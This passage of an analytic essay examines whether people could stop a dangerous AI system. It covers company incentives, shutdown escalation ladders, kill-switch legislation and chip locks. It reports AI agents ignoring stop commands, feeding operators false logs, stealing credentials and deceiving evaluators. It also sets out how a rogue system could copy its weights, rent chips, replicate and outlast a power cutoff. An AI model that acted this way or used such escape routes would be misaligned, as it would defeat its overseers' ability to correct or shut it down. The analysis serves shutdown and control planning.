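The fourth assumption may be the hardest to satisfy. After a shutdown, a company might strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the system, and keep doing so until the system was dangerous but could no longer reach the button. Society might also come to depend on a system that worked for years before finding a way to switch itself off. Conitzer presents the idea as an addition to other safeguards. Its main advantage is that the shutdown does not depend on people making the right decision at the time, when the system's benefits may tempt them to keep it running.

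### What stopping costs a company

Vermeer, the RAND scientist, told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned" to use such a switch. A shutdown disrupts a company's operations and weakens its competitive position before the company knows whether the alarm was real.

A company that thinks only of its own finances will stop a system if

chance the alarm is right × damage × share of the damage the company pays > cost of stopping

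Suppose stopping a system would cost its company $50 million in sales. An alarm has a 1% chance of being right, and if it is right, leaving the system on will cause $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million, four times the cost of stopping. But if the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its expected loss is $20 million, so it leaves the system on. Stopping is worthwhile for society if the chance of a real problem is above 0.25%, but for the company only if it is above 2.5%.

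The calculation leaves out the company's reputation and its staff's consciences, which favour stopping, and competition from rivals, which favours carrying on. A customer who switches to a competitor during a pause may never return, so even a short pause can have lasting costs. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was pausing some work on its models, days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that the two companies might end up releasing models on different timetables just as both prepared to sell shares to the public.

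If every company paused together, none would lose customers to the others. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower progress at the frontier, and according to Hall his rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed him. Their support is consistent with each company finding a joint pause easier than pausing alone, though making a public statement takes little effort.

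### Services and users that rely on AI

When a hospital, a bank or a government office relies on an AI system, shutting it down harms other people as well as the company that provides it. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) warns that a forced shutdown, which several bills in the US Congress would make possible, could disrupt daily work around the world. Organisations therefore need a plan for working without the system.

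Reliance on a system can change which decision is best for everyone overall, as well as which is best for the person deciding. Suppose that in the earlier example so many services depend on the system that stopping it costs $2 billion in total instead of $50 million. Someone who counted everybody's losses equally would then stop it only if the chance of a real problem were above 10%, up from 0.25%. If an alarm had a 1% chance of being right, the sensible choice would change from stopping the system to leaving it running, although the system is as dangerous as before.

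Organisations can reduce the disruption of switching off an AI system by keeping staff who know how to do its work, or by having a second AI supplier. A second supplier helps if one company's model fails, but not if an emergency order covers every advanced model. Backup staff are expensive, so managers are likely to cut them first.

Some users also become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, including some who said they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI had removed the model as part of a product update, so the episode does not show that users could reverse an emergency shutdown. But users got GPT-4o back without anyone having to deceive or threaten the company, and without the model planning the protests.

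Emotional attachment to AI systems could make a shutdown harder if it became common. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) mentions the growing number of people who describe leading models as close friends, and others who are trying to reduce the stigma of romantic relationships with AI. A politician who ordered the shutdown of a popular AI companion would face angry voters immediately, while the people protected by the shutdown might never know they had been in danger.

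### Disagreement about the evidence

People may be willing to stop a dangerous system but disagree about whether a particular system is dangerous. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, told Hall that people might have to decide before they had all the information. Waiting for more evidence is often sensible, but a fast system can do damage in the meantime.

A company can settle part of this disagreement in advance by deciding what to do when nobody is sure. OpenAI described such a rule in August 2026. When its monitoring system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A test was allowed to continue in June because of uncertainty that, under the rule as written, would now be a reason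 to stop it.

Under the rule, OpenAI will have to pause harmless work whenever a false alarm takes more than half an hour to investigate. If 49 alarms in 50 were false and all of them took longer than that, the company would pause 49 harmless activities for each dangerous one. A written rule is a good start, but whether staff follow it will depend on how often it interrupts harmless work. Under pressure to finish a training run, they might start to dismiss alarms too quickly or ask for a less sensitive monitor. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making such a system work.

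Informed people can disagree widely about whether to pause AI work, as the public statements of August 2026 show. OpenAI and Anthropic both knew about the summer's break-ins and had experienced safety teams, yet OpenAI paused some of its work and Anthropic saw no need to. Both may have been right, since their models and safeguards differed. An outsider could not easily have told whether Anthropic's confidence came from its evidence or from what it stood to lose by slowing down.

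### Institutions that need people less

This section has so far assumed that the people who want a system stopped still have influence over whoever controls the switch. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose that influence without any AI system seizing power.

Governments and companies serve people partly because citizens vote, consumers choose what to buy, and workers can strike. These institutions also can't function without people. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers. A government that treats its population badly enough risks a poorer economy, a mutiny or a revolution.

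If AI could do most of this work better and more cheaply, a company that insisted on human staff would lose business to competitors that used AI, and a country that kept people in charge of its defences might fall behind its rivals. Workers would earn a smaller share of income, so businesses would have less reason to make what workers want. A state that taxed AI companies' profits instead of wages would depend less on its citizens' skills and goodwill. AI companies could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would speed up these changes.

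In this scenario, each AI system may do exactly what its owner asks. Every data centre could have an off switch that goes unused, because the owners profit from the systems and the people who object have little bargaining power left. A government that tried to shut the systems down would lose tax revenue, public services and perhaps its defences. Paying everyone an income from AI profits would ease poverty but not the loss of influence, since the state would support people without depending on them in return.

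Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but no longer decide much about the economy or the state. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues think absolute disempowerment could end in extinction, though most of the harm they describe would come long before that.

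The best historical evidence they offer comes from states that live on oil revenue. These governments need less from taxpayers and often listen to them less. Norway is an exception that grew rich on oil and remained a democracy. But it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and its government still needed Norwegians to run the country. Norway's case suggests that today's democracies have some protection, but it doesn't show that this protection would last if the state needed almost nobody.

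*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their power. This assumption is questionable because workers who were losing their incomes would probably vote, strike and protest while these still worked, and they might well succeed in slowing AI down. Kulveit and colleagues answer that economic, political and cultural pressures reinforce one another, and that AI-assisted policing could make protest less effective. The outcome is uncertain and depends largely on whether people object early enough.

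The scenario is also a problem for the argument from dependence. People can control AI partly because it needs their labour, and they can influence companies and governments partly for the same reason, so automation would weaken both kinds of control at once.

### When companies did stop

Companies do sometimes give up time and money for safety. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years to allow more testing. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) reports Altman's explanation that the company could not take the weights back once released. OpenAI published them the following month.

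OpenAI made larger sacrifices in 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. In early August, OpenAI could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

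On September 3, less than a month later, OpenAI released the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity and said that the company had significantly strengthened its protections. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that only businesses had access at first, so that they could repair their weaknesses. So the finding delayed and restricted the release but did not prevent it. Releasing the model may have been the right decision if the new protections were good enough, but OpenAI also had a strong commercial reason to release it.

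The clearest case came at the end of September, when OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model had shown high levels of deception and had been willing to go beyond what people asked without checking back. OpenAI gave up a finished product because of this behavior, without any government ordering it to.

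| What the company stopped | Who decided | Were customers already using it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | OpenAI | No |
| OpenAI's training, for two weeks | OpenAI | No |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra, for under a month | OpenAI | No |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | No |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic, after a US order | Yes |

These cases are good evidence against the view that companies always give in to commercial pressure. But in all four of its decisions, OpenAI stopped something customers were not yet using, and it still had the original Astra to sell when it shelved GPT-6.1. Anthropic did withdraw models from customers, but only under government pressure and three days after launching Fable 5, when few customers could have built much on it.

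None of the five tested whether a company would voluntarily switch off, for safety reasons, a model that millions of people had used for years. Doing so would cost far more, and a developer can avoid facing that decision by running its most demanding tests before release, when stopping still costs little.

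## Whether people could find a running system and cut it off

People who have decided to stop a system still have to find it and reach it. This is easiest when the developer owns the servers and knows which ones the system is running on. Cutting their power or disconnecting them from the network may then be enough. Vermeer compared this to unplugging a cable when he spoke to Hall, and he thinks such local measures could be enough for the kinds of incident that have happened so far.

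Fortune (2026) describes a small example in which Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure AI agents behave, watched her own agent delete her emails in bulk. She had told it not to act without her approval, and it carried on after she repeatedly told it to stop. She still controlled the machine, so she was finally able to shut the agent down. It helped that she was watching and knew exactly which program to stop.

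A powerful system usually runs across many computers, so unplugging one machine won't stop it, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Its developer can still stop every copy with a central control program if someone has kept track of them all. OpenAI did not fully do this in July, when it at first missed one version of the models behind the Hugging Face attack. The company now wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These would act without waiting for staff to investigate an alarm, but they would also make false alarms more disruptive.

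### Six steps, from an alarm to the power grid

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, gives the fullest account of what happens when the easy methods fail. It covers only what US authorities could do inside the United States, and it excludes misuse and ordinary breakdowns because in those cases the authorities can order the system's owner to act. The paper lists the possible responses in order of escalation.

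| Step | Who has to act | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitoring | Developer, or the company using the model | Someone watching closely | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is paying attention |
| 2. Cancelling passwords and disconnecting voluntarily | Developer, cloud provider | A full list of the system's accounts and keys | The system holds some that nobody knows about |
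| 3. Shutting down the model | Developer | Control of every copy | Copies run on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shutting down the building | Data centre operator | An operator who agrees, or a court order | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and courts take time |
| 5. Forcing a disconnection from the internet | Network companies, internet exchanges, the building's operator | Cooperation from every company with a line into the building | One missed line is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
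| 6. Cutting off grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | A legal power, and a building with no supply of its own | Backup power keeps the building running, or the system uses computers abroad |

Each step in cutting off a running system tends to disrupt more than the one before. Cancelling a password affects one agent, while cutting a building's power affects everyone who rents servers there.

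OpenAI had trouble with the first two steps in 2026, when staff let a test continue after an alarm and agents reused keys that earlier agents had left behind.

Six layers of protection sound reassuring, and they would be if they failed independently. Suppose each of the first five steps had a 1 in 10 chance of failing. All five would then fail together only once in 100,000 cases. But Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could cause several failures itself, by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown or by taking over the computers that would carry it out. Suppose that one system in 100 is good enough at this to defeat each step with a 90% chance. Then

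chance that all five fail ≈ 0.01 × 0.9⁵ + 0.99 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.6%

That is about 1 in 170, almost 600 times the first figure, although 99 in 100 systems are no more dangerous than before. These numbers are invented, but they show that adding steps helps much less if the same system can get past all of them.

### An agent in a rented building

Colgan and colleagues focus on a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that people can identify, and they give an invented example. They focus less on threats to civilisation because officials facing one might ignore the legal obstacles.

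A developer licenses a closed model to a mid-sized firm, which trains it further for commercial hacking work. The firm runs the agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, a building where many companies share space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and starts extracting payments that it calls consulting fees.

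The agent feeds the firm false logs, so monitoring shows nothing wrong. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of the credentials to cancel. The developer can't shut the agent down either, because the licence restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the finished agent or the machines it runs on.

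OpenAI's agents have already stolen credentials and looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts. An agent that deceives its own operator for weeks while attacking hundreds of others is still speculative, since none of the 2026 incidents involved one.

The data centre's operator could still switch the machines off. But it would have to cut off a paying customer whose logs look normal, at the request of officials who may not be able to prove their case. If the operator refused, the officials would have to go to court. Colgan and colleagues think court action is the realistic route to a shutdown when companies won't act voluntarily, and they call cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop".

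### Why cutting the power is slow

They identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail today, including the difficulty of finding the building, its backup power, and several uncertainties about who has the legal authority to act. They conclude that if an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its electricity fast enough.

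According to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026), the power grid's rules don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site in an emergency, or for a building whose computers could harm people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order a disconnection, but the AI system could copy itself elsewhere while the judge considered the request.

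Even an immediate order might not stop the machines, because data centres can run on backup power. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running this way. US officials sometimes rely on this backup power. In July 2026, the Energy Department told East Coast data centres to switch to their generators during a heatwave to free grid power for residents' air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

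Generators need fuel, so the authorities could also stop deliveries and wait. If a building had enough fuel for 48 hours, the system would have two more days to act.

Some new data centres may not use the grid at all. By October 2026 developers had proposed more than 115 gigawatts of off-grid gas plants for data centres, according to figures quoted in *Clean energy's role in the AI transformation* (Haq, 2026). Developers may never build many of these plants. A grid operator could not cut the power to a data centre that runs on one, so officials would have to close a gas pipeline or get the plant's owner to cooperate.

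For the first few hours, cutting the network lines would probably matter more than cutting the power. A system with electricity but no connection can't reach its victims or send out copies of itself. But a large data centre may have lines from many companies, and people would have to cut all of them.

### What a system needs to run somewhere else

Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move faster than people can respond. People are too late if

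time to move < time to notice + time to decide + time to cut off

To move, a system needs its weights, suitable chips, a way to pay for them or take them, and enough secrecy to keep them.

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fill two terabytes. A connection that carries ten gigabits a second could copy them in about 27 minutes, and one a tenth as fast would take about four and a half hours. Either copy would finish well before a court could act. But an agent doesn't automatically have access to the file containing its own model, any more than a person using a chatbot does, so it would have to break into the place where the developer keeps the file. The developer can also slow the theft by limiting how fast data can leave that place. At ten megabits a second, the copy would take more than 18 days, which gives people a much better chance of noticing.

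None of this protects an open model, because anyone can already download the weights.

The chips must have enough memory to hold the weights. If each chip has 200 gigabytes, a two-terabyte model needs at least ten. Training the same model takes vastly more. The trillion-parameter model described earlier needed 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. If training lasts 90 days and each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, then

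chips for training = 1.8 × 10²⁶ / (90 × 86,400 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 58,000

Training this model takes a site with tens of thousands of chips, but a server cabinet could hold enough chips to run it. Colgan and colleagues therefore expect the places that could run a dangerous system to be more numerous, smaller and harder to see than the places that could have produced it. Inspectors who watched every large training site would miss most of the places that could run such a system.

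Renting ten of the chips at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost $720 a day, which a system could cover with a modest fraud. It might also use somebody else's machines without permission. In March 2026 Fortune reported that a Chinese AI agent had secretly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

Staying hidden may be the hardest part. Ten chips use perhaps 10 to 15 kilowatts, which is easy to overlook in a building that uses thousands of times as much. But somebody receives the electricity bill, and the owner of hijacked machines may notice that they have slowed down or are sending unusual network traffic. A system that tried to avoid attention would have to do less, which would also limit the harm.

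### What makes a system hard to stop

Being able to move is one of several properties that make a system hard to stop. A system might become influential faster than people can react, or hide its influence or aims until it is too late. It might have no single point of failure. People might depend on it so heavily that stopping it would hurt them. It might defend itself through hacking, threats, or legal and political protection. It might also copy itself. These properties come in degrees, and a system doesn't need all of them to be hard to stop.

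Companies deliberately build in some of the properties that make a running system hard to shut down. Software engineers regard a single point of failure as a serious flaw, so they design important services to keep running when some machines lose power. Customers want this reliability, but it also makes the service harder to shut down in an emergency. Companies have much less reason to build systems that hide their aims or replicate without permission, so those properties are more likely to come from mistakes, from criminals or from a system's own planning.

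Replication is particularly troublesome because partial success may achieve little. If the number of copies multiplies by g each day, and people find and remove a share s of them each day, the number falls only if

g × (1 − s) < 1, or s > 1 − 1/g

If the copies double every day, people must remove more than half of them daily to reduce their number. If the copies grow tenfold each day, people must remove more than 90%. A single large clean-up isn't enough. If people removed 99% of 10,000 copies and then stopped, the remaining 100 would pass 10,000 again after seven days of doubling.

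Computer viruses can spread this way because they run on almost any machine, but a large AI model can't. Each copy needs a group of suitable chips, and the owners usually watch these closely because they are expensive. A small model that runs on a laptop can run on many more machines, but it is less capable. Growth would therefore slow long before every computer was running a copy. How soon it slowed would depend largely on how well people protect their data centres.

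### Stopping a system that has spread worldwide

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) classifies catastrophic loss-of-control incidents by whether regaining control would be possible with extremely high losses or impossible. If it would be impossible, he thinks people must invest immediately in resilience, so that a system has fewer ways to attack them.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for RAND, Vermeer (2025) considered three drastic measures for regaining control. He looked only at measures with global reach that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. He assumed that a rogue system had spread around the world or soon would, that it posed an imminent catastrophic threat, and that it could survive without human maintenance, which no current system can do.

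A nuclear warhead that explodes in space produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates high voltages in wires on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse's electric field reaches about 50,000 volts per metre. That would put about 500 volts across a one-centimetre piece of metal, which could destroy small electronic components. But a windowless building with metal walls weakens the field about tenfold, which would cut the 500 volts to 50, and large data centres may offer this kind of protection. Vermeer thinks nobody could know the real effect without setting off a pulse.

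The number of explosions would also be enormous. Each would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about

15 million km² / 100,000 km² = 150

The nuclear explosions would have to be spaced out in time, because the atmosphere needs to recover after each one. They would probably damage power grids more than well-shielded computers. Losing the grids could cut off the AI's electricity, but it would also deprive people of the power and communications they needed to fight it. Other nuclear states might take the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

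**Shutting down the internet.** The internet has no central switch, so Vermeer considered three places to attack it. One is the routing system, through which networks exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If all the largest networks withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. To make that happen, the US government would have to control nearly all of those networks, and most are probably based abroad.

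The domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, would be an easier target. Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, operate its 13 root servers. If those servers were shut down, most lookups would still work for about a day because many other computers keep copies of the records. The shutdown would disrupt people more than the AI, which could store the numerical addresses and use them directly.

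People could also disconnect the cables. There are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But private lines and satellites would still carry some of it, and disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites.

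These shutdowns would all disrupt banking, emergency services and the control systems of power plants and factories, and none would remove the AI from the machines it already occupied. People would have to remove it separately, without the internet to coordinate the work.

**AI against AI.** Vermeer describes two kinds of specialised program. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue system. A "hunter/killer" would look for copies of the system and delete them. Both would need to break into computers that the rogue system had taken over, so people would be releasing powerful hacking software to stop it. It would be sensible to build an off switch into these programs, but the rogue system might find it and use it to disable them.

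The hunter would also have to be free enough to outfight its opponent while still obeying people, and Vermeer suspects these requirements may be incompatible. Its one large advantage would be computing power, since people could give it whole data centres to run on while its opponent would have to scavenge.

Vermeer rates specialised AI as the most promising of the three options, though still highly speculative. He suggests that people could combine them by releasing the AI tools first, then restricting the internet, and keeping the nuclear option as a last resort. This order makes sense because AI tools that spread through the internet can't spread once it is down.

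He concludes that existing tools would probably not stop a system that had spread worldwide. But he excluded any option that needs long coordination with other countries, so his conclusion is not evidence that a coordinated response would fail. If governments had agreed on a plan in advance, many could isolate their own data centres at the same time, with far less damage than a nuclear pulse would do.

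### What people did in an exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises that RAND ran in 2025, in which no such agreement existed. In four two-hour sessions, 50 people played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were mostly analysts from RAND and similar organisations.

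The scenario began with a huge cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and spread around the world, and were taking over factories.

In the first part, the players argued about who was behind the attack because the answer determined how they wanted to respond. They wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if it was China but get China's help in locking down networks if it was a rogue AI, and the United States could hardly do both at once.

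In every session, players wanted to shut down machines that might be compromised but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which machines were most at risk or how to coordinate with the companies that made them, some of which were foreign. When they wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors, which doesn't show what to disconnect first. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, since a compromised machine might not respond to a command sent over a network.

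The players found steps that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and better protecting military communications. But many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the scenario.

RAND wrote that spread into the scenario, so the exercises can't show how likely it is. They are better evidence about preparation, because experienced people agreed fairly quickly on the kinds of things they wanted to switch off, then found that nobody had worked out how to do it.

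### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, would give the US government direct power to order shutdowns of AI systems. It would apply to those that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. A company would be covered if it offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

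Covered companies would have to be able to stop their models from running, cut off individual accounts or all users, and shut the system down entirely. They would have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. Serious incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown, concealment from a monitoring system, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

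After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to slow, restrict or shut down the system. The Secretary would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and would act through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to court, but the request would not suspend the order. Disobeying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

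The bill had not become law by the end of November, when it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the current session ended, and he had just won a senior post in his party's leadership.

The bill would mainly strengthen the second and third steps of the Brown ladder. A supporter of the bill told Roll Call that no law currently guarantees that a developer can shut down its own model (*AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The bill would also settle who decides when a company and the government disagree. So far, the government has had to improvise. In June, it imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it lifted them later that month.

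The bill would hardly change the higher steps. Its orders go to AI companies, so they would give officials no new authority over power utilities or network providers. In Colgan and colleagues' example, the mid-sized firm probably earns too little to be covered, and the developer has no control over the agent. The Secretary could widen the definitions each year, based partly on how developers release their weights, but no order can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

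The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill appeared, began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that it no longer counted as a test once the agents reached another company's servers, but the bill's wording is unclear on this. The 15-day deadline is also too long for agents that can take over servers within hours, as they did at Hugging Face.

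Some opponents think a compulsory switch would make matters worse, an objection stated in the title of the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). The risk is real, because anyone who steals the means of shutting down a widely used system can shut it down too. If hospitals and banks relied on that system, a hostile government might use the switch to disrupt them. But the bill, which doesn't require a government-held switch, would add to this danger only if it created new routes for an intruder, because companies can already shut down their own models.

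Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. The quotation in the title refers to superintelligences that the US might create. A British switch could stop a system in a British data centre, but not one running in Virginia. This is a good reason to seek agreements with other countries, but a weaker reason to do without a switch at home, since Britain might one day need to cut off one of its own data centres.

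### Chips that stop by themselves

Mark Nitzberg, the Berkeley researcher, suggested to Hall a switch that would make every data-centre chip stop working unless it received a message from the authorities each minute. The authorities could stop a rogue system by no longer sending the message, without having to find the system or persuade anyone to disconnect it. Backup generators and off-grid gas plants would not keep the chips running.

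The ability to disable chips by remote signal would close the gaps in the highest-level shutdown options better than any law about electricity. It could also reach chips abroad, if other countries accepted chips that a foreign government could disable. Many would probably refuse, or would want to control the signal themselves.

A signal that chips need to keep running would have to be extremely reliable. Each chip would need one message a minute, or 525,600 a year. If one message in a million failed to arrive, independently of the others, each chip would stop about once every two years. A group of 58,000 chips training a model together would have roughly 84 stoppages a day. Engineers could avoid most of these by letting chips miss a few messages before stopping, but this would delay an emergency shutdown by a few minutes. A failure that blocked the signal to every chip would be much worse,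 because it could shut down every service that ran on them.

The messages would also need digital signatures so that a rogue system could not forge them. If the system stole the signing key, it could keep its own chips running after the authorities stopped the official signal.

Existing chips are the hardest problem, because manufacturers can't easily add such a lock to hardware they have already sold. Suppose the world has ten million suitable chips and, after years of replacement, only 1% still lack the lock. That leaves 100,000 chips, enough for 10,000 groups of ten, each able to run the trillion-parameter model. The locks would still prevent a rogue system from using the other 99%, so it would have far less computing power than the people trying to stop it. But the authorities would have to find the remaining old chips one by one, and their owners might have kept them because nobody could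 switch them off.

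## How long AI will need human labour and industry

Even a rogue system that nobody could find or switch off would need electricity, spare parts and eventually new chips, all of which people now supply. If it killed those people, it would soon stop running. This strongest form of the argument from dependence appears in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, an essay from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society.

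Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead at once. The AI Impacts essay responds that the AI could lose such a conflict too, because it would still need people to maintain the infrastructure it runs on. Power stations have many parts that break, and people make and fit the replacements. GPUs, the chips that run most large models, also wear out, after about five to seven years by AI Impacts' estimate.

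An AI system can run only until it loses something it can't replace, and its chips would probably not be the first thing to fail. Without staff, much of the power grid might go down within days.

### From a quarry to a running chip

Replacing a chip takes people in many places. One supply chain starts in Spruce Pine, North Carolina, where workers quarry some of the world's purest quartz. The chip industry uses this quartz mainly for crucibles, the heat-resistant bowls in which manufacturers melt silicon from elsewhere, though FreightWaves' *How is a semiconductor made?* describes it as a source of silicon for chips. The Machine Behind AI's *Foundries & Fabrication* estimates that 70% to 90% of the high-purity quartz for crucibles comes from the Spruce Pine district.

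According to SFA Oxford, a manufacturer melts ultra-pure silicon in a crucible and cools it slowly into a single large crystal called an ingot. The manufacturer then slices the ingot into thin discs called wafers, which go to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. According to Taiwan News, the foundry covers each wafer with thin films and a light-sensitive coating, prints a pattern on it with ultraviolet light, and etches the pattern. The most advanced machines produce that light by vaporising droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. Globaia's *AI Chain* lists tin among the less obvious ingredients of AI, along with neon gas from Ukrainian steel mills.

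Other companies then package the chip with memory and build it into a server, which technicians install in a data centre.

Machines already do much of this work, but people dig, drive, repair and adjust at every stage. AI Impacts adds that only a few companies, scattered around the world, can carry out each step, and that much of their engineers' knowledge is not written down. An AI system that could run nine out of ten steps by itself still could not get new chips without people to do the rest.

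A system might avoid part of the problem by using equipment people left behind. The trillion-parameter model described earlier needs about ten chips, which use 10 to 15 kilowatts. If a solar panel averages 70 watts over day and night, 140 to 210 panels and some batteries would keep the model running without a grid. A good electrician could build that, so a capable AI with good enough robots probably could too. It could take more chips from abandoned data centres and spend years learning to make new ones.

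AI Impacts would call this a gamble, because the system's future would depend on skills it had never tried. It could practise first, but people would notice an AI making its own chips or running its own power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims. It could also force or persuade skilled workers to carry on, but it would need a very large number of them in many countries.

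One reader of the essay objected that any system able to kill everyone in an instant would already have made sure it could manage without people. That is probably true of a system that plans well, so the argument is mainly that a sensible AI would not kill everyone while it still needs their labour.

The argument also assumes that the system cares about its future. AI Impacts accepts this and notes that a system without long-term goals would have less reason to seize power. But a system that plans badly could still be dangerous, and its dependence on people would not prevent the harm. Another reader described an AI that takes over a large share of the world's computers, communications and power without thinking through the consequences, does terrible damage, and breaks down when nobody is left to maintain it. The reader compared this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. Anthropic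 found that Mythos 5 discounted signs that it was attacking real systems, which is a small reason to take such recklessness seriously.

### What self-sufficiency would require

This protection ends when AI becomes what Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, calls self-sufficient. Ajeya Cotra works at METR and was one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. She defines self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they need, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died.

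Such a population would have to repair its power lines, buildings and machines before they failed, and it would also have to grow. At first it could grow by rewriting its software to fit more copies on the same chips, but Cotra expects those savings to run out. After that it would have to mine quartz, make wafers, build data centres and find new sources of energy as the old ones became scarce.

Being able to do the necessary work would not be enough to make an AI self-sufficient. If people still ran all the power plants, an AI that could run one would lack the robots to take over quickly. Cotra expects the gap between ability and self-sufficiency to be short, since companies would race to automate their own production once they could.

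Operating without human labour and industry is much harder for an AI than paying its own bills. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) examines the prospect of AI agents that earn money, buy computing time and copy themselves without human involvement. Such an agent could operate without an owner, but it would still rely on the staff of the company that rented it the servers.

In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra later divided automation into three milestones, based on what would happen to an industry if all its people left.

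loss from removing people = 1 − (output without people / output with people)

Farming would lose 100% of its output without people, because tractors do nothing by themselves. An industry reaches what she calls adequacy when machines can first produce something without people, however slowly and badly. It reaches parity when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people, and supremacy when removing the people would raise output. Chess programs have already reached supremacy, since a human partner adds nothing to a modern program's play.

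Barely self-sufficient AI is roughly AI that has reached adequacy in the industries that produce AI. Cotra thinks AI is very close to adequacy in AI research and would not be shocked if it had already passed that point. AI is further from adequacy in physical production.

### Robots that last a week

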